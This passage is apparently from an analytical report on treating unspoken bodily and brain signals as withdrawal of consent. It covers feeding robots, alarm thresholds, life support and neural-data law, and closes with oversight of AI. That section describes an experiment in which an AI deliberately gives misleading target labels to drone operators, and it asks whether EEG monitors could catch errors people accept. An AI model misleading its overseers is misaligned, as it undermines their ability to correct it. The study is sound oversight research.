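| Change to the example | False alarms in ten hours | Share of alarms that are real | Should the robot stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 1.1% | Yes, just |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 93.23% | 487 | 0.2% | No |
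| Sensitivity and specificity of 99.97% | 2 | 32% | Yes |
| One withdrawal in 100 hours | 90 | 0.1% | No |
| One check per bite, 30 bites a meal | 7 or 8 | 12% | Yes |

The two alternative accuracies are the ends of the confidence interval for the keyword test, so even that experiment leaves the answer open.

Checking less often is probably the easiest improvement. A feeding robot that checks for withdrawal of permission only as the fork approaches the mouth has fewer chances to be wrong, and it loses little because nothing unwanted happens while the arm is at rest. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports a similar benefit from an experiment in which users directed a robot arm to fetch a drink. When computer vision took over part of the work, the average number of commands per task fell from 28.9 to 9.4, and wrong commands fell from 2.25 to 0.35.

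A threshold near 1% also requires very accurate probabilities. Just after the monkeys in Peixoto and colleagues' study seemed to change their minds, the decoder's average error was several times larger than 1%. A practical alternative, described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning*, is to try many thresholds on recorded data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Doing this for the feeding robot would require recordings of many real withdrawals.

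### Waiting for a second alarm

The robot could instead wait for two alarms in a row before stopping. If its errors are independent, the chance of false alarms at two successive checks is 0.0125², or one in 6,400. That cuts false stops over ten hours from 90 to about one. If the diner's objection lasts through both checks, the robot has a 97.5% chance of catching it, and about 46% of its stops are correct.

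Errors are rarely independent, though, because the cause of one false alarm is often still present at the next check. Chewing a crust can disturb the EEG for much longer than five seconds. The implanted detector in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* classified ten times a second whether its user was attempting a grasp, and produced a click only after enough of the last seven classifications agreed. Each classification used the latest second of data, so consecutive ones shared about nine-tenths of their data.

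Misses also cluster. Leinders and colleagues found that on nights when the woman who used an implant to call her caregivers had any missed calls, she had an average of 2.4. Some were probably repeated attempts at the same call.

If half of the feeding robot's 90 false alarms were immediately followed by another, about 45 would pass the two-alarm test, and only 2% of the alarms that passed would be real. A second check is more useful if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Chewing may disturb both EEG readings, but it would not affect the diner's answer to a question on a screen.

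Waiting for more evidence can improve accuracy, but it delays the response. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* cites an earlier implant that was 97.4% accurate when it took 2.5 seconds to respond, but only about 82% accurate when it took 0.9 seconds. If errors are independent, the feeding robot's two-alarm rule costs less than 4 units over the ten hours, compared with 91 for stopping at the first alarm. This assumes that the extra five-second delay does no harm. If the unwanted bite always arrived during the delay, every withdrawal would count as missed, the cost of the two-alarm rule would rise to 101, and stopping at the first alarm would be better.

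The robot can avoid most of this conflict by responding in stages. It could hold the fork still after the first alarm and back away or ask a question after a second alarm. Ninety pauses of five seconds would add about 22 seconds to each meal.

### Why the same evidence cannot grant permission

Suppose instead that the robot is idle and the detector looks for signs that the diner would agree to be fed. The serious mistake is now a false permission, which means feeding someone who never agreed. Let q be the probability that the diner agrees. If this mistake is still 100 times as bad as failing to feed someone who agrees, starting is the better choice only when q is greater than 100(1 − q), so q must be above 100/101, or about 99%.

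Doctors reason similarly. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

The detector from the worked example would narrowly fail this test. If the diner was as likely to agree as not, a positive reading would raise the probability of agreement to 98.75%. A detector as accurate as the one Lopes-Dias and colleagues built for error responses would raise it only to 84%.

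Both thresholds mean that the robot should act only while it is at least 99% likely that the diner agrees. A clear "yes" can make it that likely. After that, an unspoken signal may lower the probability below 99%, which is a reason to stop. Without a "yes", a weak signal cannot raise the probability enough to start. Weighing the two kinds of error therefore supports the stop-only rule, under which offering a second course or moving on to brushing the diner's teeth would need a new "yes".

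The rule allows unspoken signals to stop the robot, but that doesn't mean every alarm should. Suppose the detector with Lopes-Dias and colleagues' figures checked every five seconds for ten hours, and the person withdrew permission once in that time. The probability that an alarm reflected a real withdrawal would be only 0.07%, far below the threshold. Stopping would be worthwhile only if missing a withdrawal were about 1,360 times as bad as stopping falsely. That might be true if the robot only slowed the fork for a second, but probably not if it put the food away.

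With this detector and the original cost ratio, a signal would also justify a stop if withdrawals occurred at least once in every 530 checks, or about every 44 minutes. A diner probably refuses single bites more often than whole meals, so weak signals are better suited to delaying a bite than to ending the meal.

A good enough detector could pass the 99% test, so the formula does not rule out inferred permission in principle. Two independent positive readings from the detector in the worked example would raise an even chance of agreement to 99.98%. But somebody would have to show that the readings were independent. They would also have to test the detector on about 300 inferred permissions without a mistake to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. Asking the diner is much easier. If the diner cannot answer, a carer can decide to start the meal, as carers already do, so the rule need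 not leave anyone hungry.

### When stopping is dangerous

The rule assumes that stopping does little harm, which is not always true. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car seems to have changed their mind about the journey. Halting in a motorway lane might do ten times as much harm as carrying an unwilling passenger to the next exit. The threshold for halting would then be a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, that the passenger has withdrawn permission. Few unspoken signals could provide that much certainty.

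The braking experiments that Blankertz and colleagues describe suggest how dangerous a false stop could be. In the simulator, 18 people drove at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres behind another car, a gap that takes 0.72 seconds to cover at that speed. If a false alarm made their car brake, a driver following just as closely would have very little time to react. The team repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a test track and got similar brain signals. But the car in front in the simulator braked sharply every 20 to 40 seconds. Real emergencies are far rarer, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false on an ordinary road.

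The same problem arises in surgery. If a patient under local anaesthetic wants the surgeon to stop while a blood vessel is open, putting down the instruments immediately could be fatal. The surgeon can still end the operation, much more safely, by closing the wound first.

Designers therefore have to set a separate threshold for each possible response. Asking "Do you want to go on?" causes almost no disruption, so a 1% probability that the person has withdrawn permission may be enough. Leaving the motorway at the next exit is more disruptive and needs better evidence, and an emergency stop needs the most. Designers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a safe state, such as a parked car or a closed wound. Where the system cannot reach one quickly, it should respond to an unspoken signal only with a question.

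### Ending life support

A ventilator is the hardest case, because a patient can withdraw permission for it, but stopping it causes death. Read literally, the stop-only rule would let a machine switch off a ventilator based on an unspoken signal. The formula gives the opposite answer. Ventilating someone against their will is a serious wrong, but they can be asked again the next day, whereas nobody can undo a false stop. If a false stop is 1,000 times as bad as another day of unwanted treatment, the threshold is 99.9%.

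The rule gives the right answer if switching off the ventilator counts as an action that needs its own permission. Signs of distress could then interrupt the switch-off but never start it.

Poppe and Elger (2023), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases*, argue that some people with ALS who are completely locked in should still be able to make this decision with deliberate signals, using a brain-computer interface. To refuse further treatment, a patient only has to communicate the decision to a doctor. Assisted suicide, where it is legal, often also requires the patient to control the final act. Poppe and Elger focus on assisted suicide because they think an interface that meets this stricter requirement would also be good enough for refusing treatment.

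The patient must be able to make the decision, and this ability varies between people with ALS. Almost half have no cognitive impairment, but about 14% develop dementia. If a patient can spell out sentences, doctors can assess them in much the same way as anyone else, though more slowly. An assessment based on yes-or-no answers is much less certain. Repeating the question would not solve this, because a patient who misunderstood it could give the same wrong answer every time.

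Unlike a sudden brain injury, ALS usually gives people time to prepare. A patient can train the interface while they can still communicate with their eyes, so doctors can compare the two sets of answers. The patient can also record in advance which decisions they would want to make through it. Poppe and Elger suggest that if a patient has had a stable wish to decide their own fate, doctors might accept a lower standard of communication later, because the patient would only be repeating that wish.

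In the formula, the earlier wish raises the starting probability, so less new evidence is needed. But the wish may be a poor guide to what the person wants now. Poppe and Elger themselves cite reports of good quality of life among locked-in people who can communicate, and evidence that relatives sometimes underestimate it. Someone who expected the condition to be unbearable might have made the same mistake. It would be safer to ask the patient to state the decision again in their own words on several days. The locked-in man in Chaudhary and colleagues' study, who could spell intelligibly on about one day in three, might have managed this.

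Poppe and Elger also argue that the option could lengthen lives. They quote an account of a man with ALS who still enjoyed life but wanted assisted suicide before he lost all movement. If he had known he could decide later, he might have chosen to live longer. They admit this is speculation, and that misconduct by Birbaumer and Chaudhary has probably damaged trust in the technology. They want robust, replicable evidence that these interfaces work before anyone uses one for such a decision.

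### Alarms that people stop answering

The formula treats every false stop as equally harmful, but the hundredth may do more harm than the first if people have stopped paying attention. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). They counted 2,558,760 alarms, including silent messages, and 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. The study also describes a death reported in the news in 2010, before which the patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing.

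Even an accurate alarm may not require any action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed the care of 40 children in hospital. On the general ward, 38.9% of the alarms correctly described the child's condition, but only 1.0% required action. Similarly, a feeding robot could correctly detect that a diner was surprised when the diner did not want it to stop, and better sensors would not fix that.

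Nurses also took longer to respond to patients whose monitors had recently produced many alarms that needed no action. On the ward, the estimated response time was 7.7 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms in two hours, 11.5 minutes after 30 to 79, and 15.6 minutes after 80 or more. The study was too small to rule out other explanations, such as workload or how ill the children were.

The detector in the worked example would send a carer about 18 false alarms in two hours of meals, which is in the lowest of these groups. With an accuracy of 93.23%, it would send about 97, which is in the highest. A carer may also have to listen for alarms from other devices. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 device alarms per intensive-care patient per day.

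Experienced staff can sometimes tell which alarms matter. A larger study at the same hospital found that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action and that the mean response time was over ten minutes (PSNet, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, 2017). But nurses reached the patients who did need help in under a minute on average (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*). The hospital's researchers think the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would be important. A carer who knows the diner well might learn to do the same, but could also learn to dismiss a real objection. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, alarm fatigue is most dangerous when staff come to assume that any given alarm is probably harmless.

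A robot that halts by itself does not depend on a carer's attention, but the diner may get tired of false stops and switch the detector off. If each false stop had a 1% chance of leading the diner to do this, the detector would have about a 60% chance of being off after 90 false stops. Once off, it misses every withdrawal, so a low threshold, which looks cautious, could protect the diner less than a higher one.

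### People for whom the detector works badly

Average error rates can hide large differences between people. In five hours, one child in Bonafide and colleagues' study produced 1,430 of the study's 5,070 alarms, and the researchers left that child out of the analysis. Drew and colleagues traced many false alarms to lasting features of a patient's heartbeat, such as those caused by a pacemaker. The software repeatedly misclassified these patients' usual rhythm as dangerous.

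The same thing could happen with a detector of withdrawal. Two people using the same simulated robot had specificities of 98% and 79%. Over 7,200 checks, those rates would mean 144 false stops for one and 1,512 for the other. People with tremors, involuntary movements or unusual brain signals could be interrupted most, although they may also most need help with eating.

Raising the threshold for someone with many false stops would mean fewer interruptions to their meal but more missed objections. If the signal is worse for one person than for another, no choice of threshold can guarantee both people the same sensitivity and the same specificity. Designers can reduce the gap by calibrating the detector to each person. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors prompt staff to adjust the settings for individual patients, and that alarms for one common heart rhythm disorder sound only when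 it starts or stops. A feeding robot could likewise ignore a diner's pulse if it is usually fast, and respond only when it changes.

People who can express a preference should choose the balance between the two errors themselves, because they bear the consequences of both. The woman with the night-time call system did so. Her system originally required 12 correctly timed signals. The researchers lowered this to 11 and then to 10, hoping to miss fewer calls, but the system made two false calls the next night. They went back to 11 because she preferred fewer false calls to fewer missed ones. A designer who assumed that missed calls were always worse would have chosen a threshold she didn't want.

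Her choice could not be permanent, because the signals changed as her disease progressed. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that she gradually used the implant less, first at night and later also during the day. A threshold therefore needs regular testing, ideally while the person can still say whether the last alarm was right. Once they cannot, someone else has to choose the threshold, and can use the balance of errors the person preferred earlier as a guide.

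## What laws outside Chile say about withdrawing consent and inferring mental states

A company that sells a feeding robot may choose the robot's stopping threshold, but the law limits how the company records and analyses the diner. Data protection law has the most detailed rules on withdrawing consent. Those rules cover permission to use the diner's data, so withdrawing it would switch off the sensors but would not necessarily stop the robot from feeding the diner. Other laws restrict what a system may infer about someone's mind, in some cases even if the person agrees.

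### Withdrawing consent in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people consent to the use of their data by a statement or a "clear affirmative action", so silence is not enough. Consent must be explicit for certain kinds of data, such as health data. The GDPR does not list neural data among these, but EEG data that reveals a person's illness would count as health data.

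Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that it be "as easy to withdraw as to give consent". The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must tell people about this right before they consent. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. After withdrawal, the controller must stop any processing that relied on the consent and erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them.

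The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, describes an online festival ticket seller in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*. Customers agree to marketing with a click but have to phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw their consent. Even though the call is free, this breaks the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, because phoning takes more effort than clicking.

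Equal ease is harder to judge when a person's abilities change. Suppose the diner agreed to the EEG recording in January by typing with one finger, and by November can no longer move it. Typing a withdrawal is as easy as typing the consent was if ease is judged by the diner's abilities in January, but impossible if it is judged by those in November. Article 7(3) does not specify which date applies. Judging ease on the day of withdrawal fits the words "at any time" better, because otherwise the right would disappear as the illness progressed. On that reading, the company would have to offer new ways to withdraw, such as an attempted hand movement or an imagined keyword.

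The right also applies only if the company relied on consent. The GDPR lets organisations use health data on other grounds, including providing care and protecting the vital interests of someone physically unable to consent. If a care home relied on one of these, the diner would have no consent to withdraw and would need a different right, such as the right to object to some kinds of processing.

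### Whether an unspoken signal counts as withdrawal

The GDPR treats withdrawal of consent as a right that a person exercises. On this reading, a faster pulse would not count as withdrawal, but a diner pulling off the headset without a word would. This seems closer to the wording than a broader reading, in which a turned head or even an error-related potential is enough. One could argue for the broader reading because the GDPR requires a clear action for giving consent but sets no form for withdrawing it. Withdrawing must also be at least as easy as consenting, so it may be easier.

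The diner could avoid the problem by agreeing at the start to be recorded only until the detector reports a likely objection. Since consent must be specific, any recording after that would lack consent, whether or not the reaction counted as a withdrawal. The GDPR already allows something similar for online services, whose users can object "by automated means", such as a browser setting that sends the objection for them. In both cases, the person decides in advance what the automatic signal will mean.

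Without such an agreement, it is less clear whether a controller that detects a possible objection must act on it. Article 7(1) requires controllers to be able to show that the person consented, and other provisions require them to process data fairly and build safeguards into their systems. None of these provisions expressly requires a controller to act on a guess about someone's state of mind. But if the robot's software estimated that the diner probably objected to the headset, and the company kept recording without asking, the company would find it hard to show that it had treated the diner fairly.

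A duty to ask is more plausible than a duty to stop at every alarm, because most alarms from today's detectors would be false. But a company could avoid even a duty to ask by never looking for objections. The GDPR also requires controllers to collect no more data than they need, which makes it difficult to justify adding sensors only to detect whether the diner objects to being monitored.

### Withdrawing consent in American states

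The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the rules on neural data come mainly from the states. Spivack and Victory compared the first four state laws in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*. In Colorado, a company whose customer withdraws consent must delete the sensitive data within a reasonable time, or make them permanently anonymous or inaccessible. If the customer has not interacted with the company for 24 months, it must ask for consent again before continuing. Permission that expires could protect a diner who loses the ability to object, but someone with a progressive disease could lose that ability long before the 24 months are up.

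Montana requires companies to give people a way to revoke consent and have their data destroyed. The requirement does not apply if the person consented in writing to a clinical trial and its use of their data. Someone who received an implanted brain-computer interface in a trial might therefore have to rely on research ethics rules instead.

Connecticut's privacy law is the closest to the GDPR. Revoking consent must be at least as easy as giving it, and the company must stop processing as soon as practicable, within 15 days at most. That limit is reasonable for a marketing database but too long for a diner who withdraws consent during a meal.

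California lets people limit how a company uses their sensitive information, but it does not require the company to get consent before collecting neural data. The company may still do what is necessary to provide the service an average customer would expect. If a feeding robot's advertised service includes watching for objections, a Californian diner could not use this right to stop the watching. They could still ask the company to delete the data and not to sell it, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026).

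Vermont's law, passed in June 2026, defines consent as "a clear affirmative act" and excludes hovering over content or closing it, according to the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). The law in effect rules out inferring permission from these unspoken signals, but it has no matching rule against treating them as a withdrawal.

A second Vermont bill, H.814, would originally have prohibited electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent. Legislators removed that prohibition before passing the bill in May 2026. The final version recognises rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought but provides no way to enforce them. It also gives the state's AI council until 15 January 2027 to recommend further protections.

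### Banning inferences at work and in education

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, even with their consent. The Act's recitals note that employees and students have less power than those who run these systems. They also cite doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues found the same variation in their review of facial expressions.

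The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop could not scan its staff for signs of guilt to prevent theft. Monitoring employees' stress in general does not count as medical. Pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so a system that only detects whether a lorry driver is tired falls outside the ban.

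The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions probably covers systems that do so from neural recordings. The Act mentions brain interfaces when explaining its separate ban on manipulation, but not in the emotion ban. The Commission limits the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data from the technical processing of people's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EEG measures a physiological characteristic. Unlike the GDPR's definition, the AI Act's does not require that the data could identify someone. An employer who records EEG without inferring emotions would not break this ban, although data protection law would still apply.

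It is less clear whether a detector of withdrawn permission infers an emotion. A person can calmly decide to stop, and the Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions "emotions or intentions", which suggests that the two are different. The ban, however, mentions only emotions. A detector that reported "this worker wants the robot to stop" might therefore be legal, while one that reported "this worker is annoyed with the robot" would need an exception. Engineers could train both on the same signals, and an error-related potential could make the distinction even harder to draw, since the Act lists surprise as an emotion.

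Whether the ban applies also depends on location, and it does not cover a diner at home. In a care home, only the carers are at work, so a robot that watched a resident's face would have to avoid inferring the mood of the carer beside them. In a school, a robot that inferred a disabled pupil's distress would need to qualify under the medical or safety exception. Elsewhere, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people exposed to it.

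California's Assembly Bill 1883 similarly prohibits employers from using AI tools that monitor an employee's emotional state or collect neural data, but allows surveillance tools for safety, as HR Dive reported when the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Unlike the EU ban, it covers the collection of neural data even if the employer infers nothing from them.

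### What counts as neural data

Six US states have added neural data to their general or genetic privacy laws. Delaware is the latest (*Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses*, 2026). The laws differ in which signals they cover, when companies need consent and how they treat inferences.

| State and start date | Signals covered | Consent rule | Inferences |
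|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral nervous system, if used to identify people | Consent before processing | Consent for some sensitive inferences, with exemptions |
| California, January 2025 | Central and peripheral nervous system | None in advance; people can limit use | Excludes information inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral nervous system | Express consent, and separate consent for sharing | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate |
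| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central nervous system only | Consent, possibly with an exception | No express exclusion |
| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data, as a type of sensitive data | Opt-in consent | Includes inferences used to reveal sensitive categories |
| Vermont, January 2028 | Central nervous system only | Consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary | No express exclusion in its definition |

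The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system connects them to the rest of the body. In *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, Victory (2025) explains that a broad definition of neural data could cover a smartwatch or even the movements of a computer mouse. A narrow definition can miss signals that reveal the same things. Under Montana's law, a robot that combined EEG with pupil readings, like the one Ha and colleagues tested, would be using both neural data and excluded data.

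The Connecticut exception is uncertain. Spivack and Victory say the law requires consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary for its purpose, while the Neurorights Foundation says only that consent is required. If the exception exists, a company could argue that it needs no consent to record a diner's EEG because its stop detector cannot work without it, which would leave the diner with no consent to withdraw.

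Colorado's definition excludes even more, because it covers only neural data used for identification. A stop detector does not need to identify the diner, so its EEG data would probably not count as sensitive on that basis. Victory doubts that the definition covers many consumer products, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people.

Colorado regulates inferences separately, requiring companies to get consent for those that indicate things such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. The Colorado Code of Regulations' *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data* exempts some inferences about people over 13, on conditions that include an obvious purpose and deletion within 24 hours. The inference that a diner wants to stop is not obviously about health. But if the company went on to infer depression from a month of refused meals, it would need consent unless the exemption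 applied.

In California, the stricter rules apply only when a company uses neural data to infer characteristics about someone, and a passing wish to stop eating may not count as a characteristic. Victory notes that Montana legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law without changing its definition of the companies covered. Read literally, the law might not apply to a headset maker that never handles genetic data.

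Many makers of feeding robots would also be too small for these laws to cover. Colorado's law applies to companies that handle at least 100,000 people's data a year, or 25,000 if the company also makes money from selling data. Delaware's threshold is 10,000 consumers, and Vermont's is 3,000 for sensitive data. A company with 500 diners would fall below all of these thresholds, but Cooley points out that Connecticut's law covers any business that processes sensitive data. Vermont also exempts some health care providers and the health information they hold, which federal law already protects.

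In September 2025, US Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act (Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act), which went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how to protect neural data and related data, such as eye movements and heart rate variability, that can reveal mental states, but it would not itself give anyone a right to withdraw consent. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. For now, the FTC can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that it has to judge what is unfair or deceptive case by case.

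### UNESCO, the OECD and Europe's ethics advisers

In November 2025, UNESCO's General Conference adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, as Debnath reports in *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy* (2026). The recommendation stresses informed consent but contains no enforceable prohibitions, according to Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026). It also warns that consent may mean little where one side has much more power, as an employer does over an employee.

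Stanford Law School sees a tension in relying on consent when a system draws probable conclusions about mental states that people may not understand or control. Withdrawal has the same weakness, because people cannot withdraw consent to an inference they have never heard of. A diner who can feel a headset and object to wearing it may still not know what the system infers from its signals.

The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, looks beyond individual consent in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's September 2026 statement, *Governing neuro-AI*. It argues that governments should regulate the whole infrastructure that collects and reuses neural data, including devices, models, cloud services and business practices, because these systems could infer hidden mental states and influence people through continuous feedback. The group accepts that many of these abilities are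 still unevenly developed and wants the rules to be proportionate to them.

This wider focus addresses how a trained model treats other people, which one person's withdrawal of consent cannot change. If a diner withdraws consent, a company can delete their recordings, but a model trained on those recordings may already be running in thousands of other robots.

In October 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on neurodata that included a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the companies generally treat inferred data, such as an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions, as separate from physiological data. The OECD recommends clearer rules on how to classify neurodata and on which company is responsible for what. Someone who withdraws consent needs such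 rules because the headset maker, the cloud provider and the robot company may each hold part of the data.

Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, noticed that the 16 companies dealt with medical device regulators, but almost none reported dealing with data protection authorities. The authorities that enforce the rules on withdrawing consent may therefore know little about these products. Britain's data protection regulator plans to consult on guidance about neurodata in early 2027.

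### Regulating the source of data or its use

Many of these laws protect information because it came from the nervous system. The law professor Daniel Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, calls such protection necessary but far from sufficient. He criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, but argues that even a wide definition would fail because AI can infer so much about mental activity from other data.

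Solove adds in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that inferences undermine consent. A privacy notice describes what a company collects, but the company may later infer something that isn't in the notice. Sensitive data also become nearly impossible to list when combinations of ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. A feeding robot's log of meal times and refused bites contains no neural data, but it might reveal that the diner's illness is getting worse.

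José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief supporting Girardi in the Chilean case, wants lawmakers to regulate how neural data is used. In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that this would protect both the people recorded and basic researchers without halting research. Researchers currently face definitions of neural data that differ from state to state.

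Victory also recommends that lawmakers start with the uses or outcomes that worry them, and warns that special laws for neural data encourage exaggerated beliefs about mind-reading. The legal scholar Nita Farahany supports new rights but takes a similar view of inferences. She told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that any biometric data deserve more protection when someone uses them to infer a mental state.

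Supporters of special protection reply that the brain is different because all mental activity comes from it. Yuste told The Record that anyone able to decode this activity could learn everything about a person, including memories, personality and emotions. Today's decoders are far from able to do this, as their error rates show. But recordings can be kept, and a better decoder may later extract information from a diner's old EEG that no one could extract when the diner agreed to the recording. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) compares neural information with genetic information, for which legislatures have already written special rules.

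The Neurorights Foundation also advises states to leave inferences from non-neural sensors out of neural data bills, because it considers those data much less sensitive and expects industries that depend on them to object. It says the four states that had passed neural data laws by the end of 2025 all considered and rejected the broader approach. Delaware has since passed a law covering inferences, with what the state called overwhelming support, which suggests that the political obstacle is smaller than the foundation thought. However, Delaware's rule covers only inferences that reveal a listed category, such as a health condition, so it may not cover a guess about a diner's mood from their pulse.

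Use-based rules deal better with inferences because they do not depend on which sensor the robot uses. Their weakness is that outsiders cannot easily see what a company does with a recording. Spichak reports that the Neurorights Foundation surveyed 30 user agreements for consumer neurotechnology and found that 29 gave the company rights over the user's data. A rule that applies at the moment of recording is easier to check, since a regulator can see whether a headset sends raw EEG to the cloud.

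Lawmakers can restrict both the collection of neural data and the monitoring of emotions, as California did for employers. For a feeding robot, such a law could require consent before any continuous recording of the diner's brain or body, and allow the company to use the recording only to control the robot. Selling a list of the relatives who made the diner uneasy would be illegal, whichever sensor had produced it.

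## What this means for interfaces through which people oversee AI

The main reason for acting on unspoken signals is that some people have no other way to object. This reason seldom applies to people who oversee AI systems, because most of them can speak and use their hands. They watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system through an oversight interface. A drone operator uses one to check an AI's labels, and an office worker uses one to approve emails that an AI agent has drafted. Both have permitted the system to act on their behalf, and both can withdraw that permission by pressing a key.

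Unspoken signals could still help if a supervisor's brain registered a mistake that the supervisor did not act on. Tired or hurried people often go along with a machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias. A monitor that detected their unexpressed doubts could stop the system or prompt them to look again.

### Drone operators and a misleading AI

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested this idea in virtual reality. Seventeen people wore a headset and a cap with 32 EEG electrodes, and watched a landscape as if from a drone flying 25 metres above it. Whenever an object came into view, an AI marked it with a red sight for a target or a blue one for a non-target. Participants had two and a half seconds to classify the object themselves by pressing a button, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew the AI could be wrong. Each person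 completed about 300 trials, half in daylight and half in dim light.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person on the EEG recorded around the moment the coloured sight appeared. They then used the 17 people's recordings to simulate every possible team of two, four, six or eight, so nobody saw a teammate's answer or received a warning. For teams of eight in dim light, accuracy depended heavily on how the simulation combined the members' answers.

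| How the team decided | When the AI was wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of button presses | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Button presses weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Brain signals only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Brain signals and confidence-weighted presses | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best single member | 82.6% | 91.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the majority did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. A majority usually corrects individual mistakes, but here all the members had seen the same bad advice. Brain signals helped most in these trials, although the best member of each team still did better.

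The AI gave wrong advice in only about 17% of trials, judging by the majority's accuracy of 99.0% when the AI was right and 89.4% overall. The main result therefore rests on roughly 25 trials per person. The simulation produced more than 11 million team decisions, but all of them came from the same 17 people, so they can't show how well the method would work for others.

The 68.3% figure may also be too high. The researchers kept training and test data apart while tuning each person's classifier, but then ran the final version on all of that person's trials, including those it had been trained on. It is also unclear how the classifier's output became a vote. The researchers describe it as predicting whether a person's answer would be correct, but the simulated teams needed a vote for "target" or "non-target". If the researchers used the person's button press to convert this prediction into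 a vote, the vote was not based on brain signals alone.

### When the supervisor has accepted the mistake

Activity over the front of the brain changed sharply around the button press when people rejected the AI's wrong label, and much less when they accepted it. Baker and colleagues interpret the sharp change as the effort of overriding the AI, and the flatter response as a failure to notice any conflict.

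A monitor that relied on signs of conflict could therefore fail when a supervisor most needed it. Suppose the monitor had the 70% sensitivity and 86.8% specificity of Lopes-Dias and colleagues' error detector. When the AI was wrong, the average participant answered correctly only 43.5% of the time. If people felt conflict only when they resisted the advice, then out of 100 wrong labels the monitor would flag about 30 of the roughly 44 that the person had already rejected, but only about seven of the roughly 56 that the person had accepted, and those seven only by chance.

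Visual signals looked more useful. About 270 milliseconds after the coloured sight appeared, activity towards the back of the head differed between targets and non-targets, even when the person then accepted the wrong label. Baker and colleagues conclude that the visual parts of the brain had registered the object correctly. They propose an "implicit dissent" channel that would prompt a team to reconsider when its members' brain signals contradicted their answers.

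Part of the difference could also be a response to colour, because when the AI was wrong, every target had a blue sight and every non-target a red one. The paper also gives two explanations for the classifier's success in dim light, one based on visual signals and the other on signs of effort over frontal and motor areas. Repeating the experiment with uncoloured sights could help settle this.

Even a reliable visual signal would not show that the operator wanted to stop. An operator who accepts the AI's label still wants the system to continue, so their permission remains in place whether consent is a state of mind or an act. The signal is evidence about the object on the ground, like a reading from a second camera. It justifies showing the operator the object again, but not recording that the operator objected.

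The method also depends on people being able to see mistakes at a glance. Someone who approves a contract with a faulty clause may have read the clause without noticing the fault, in which case their brain signals would not reflect it either.

### The off-switch game

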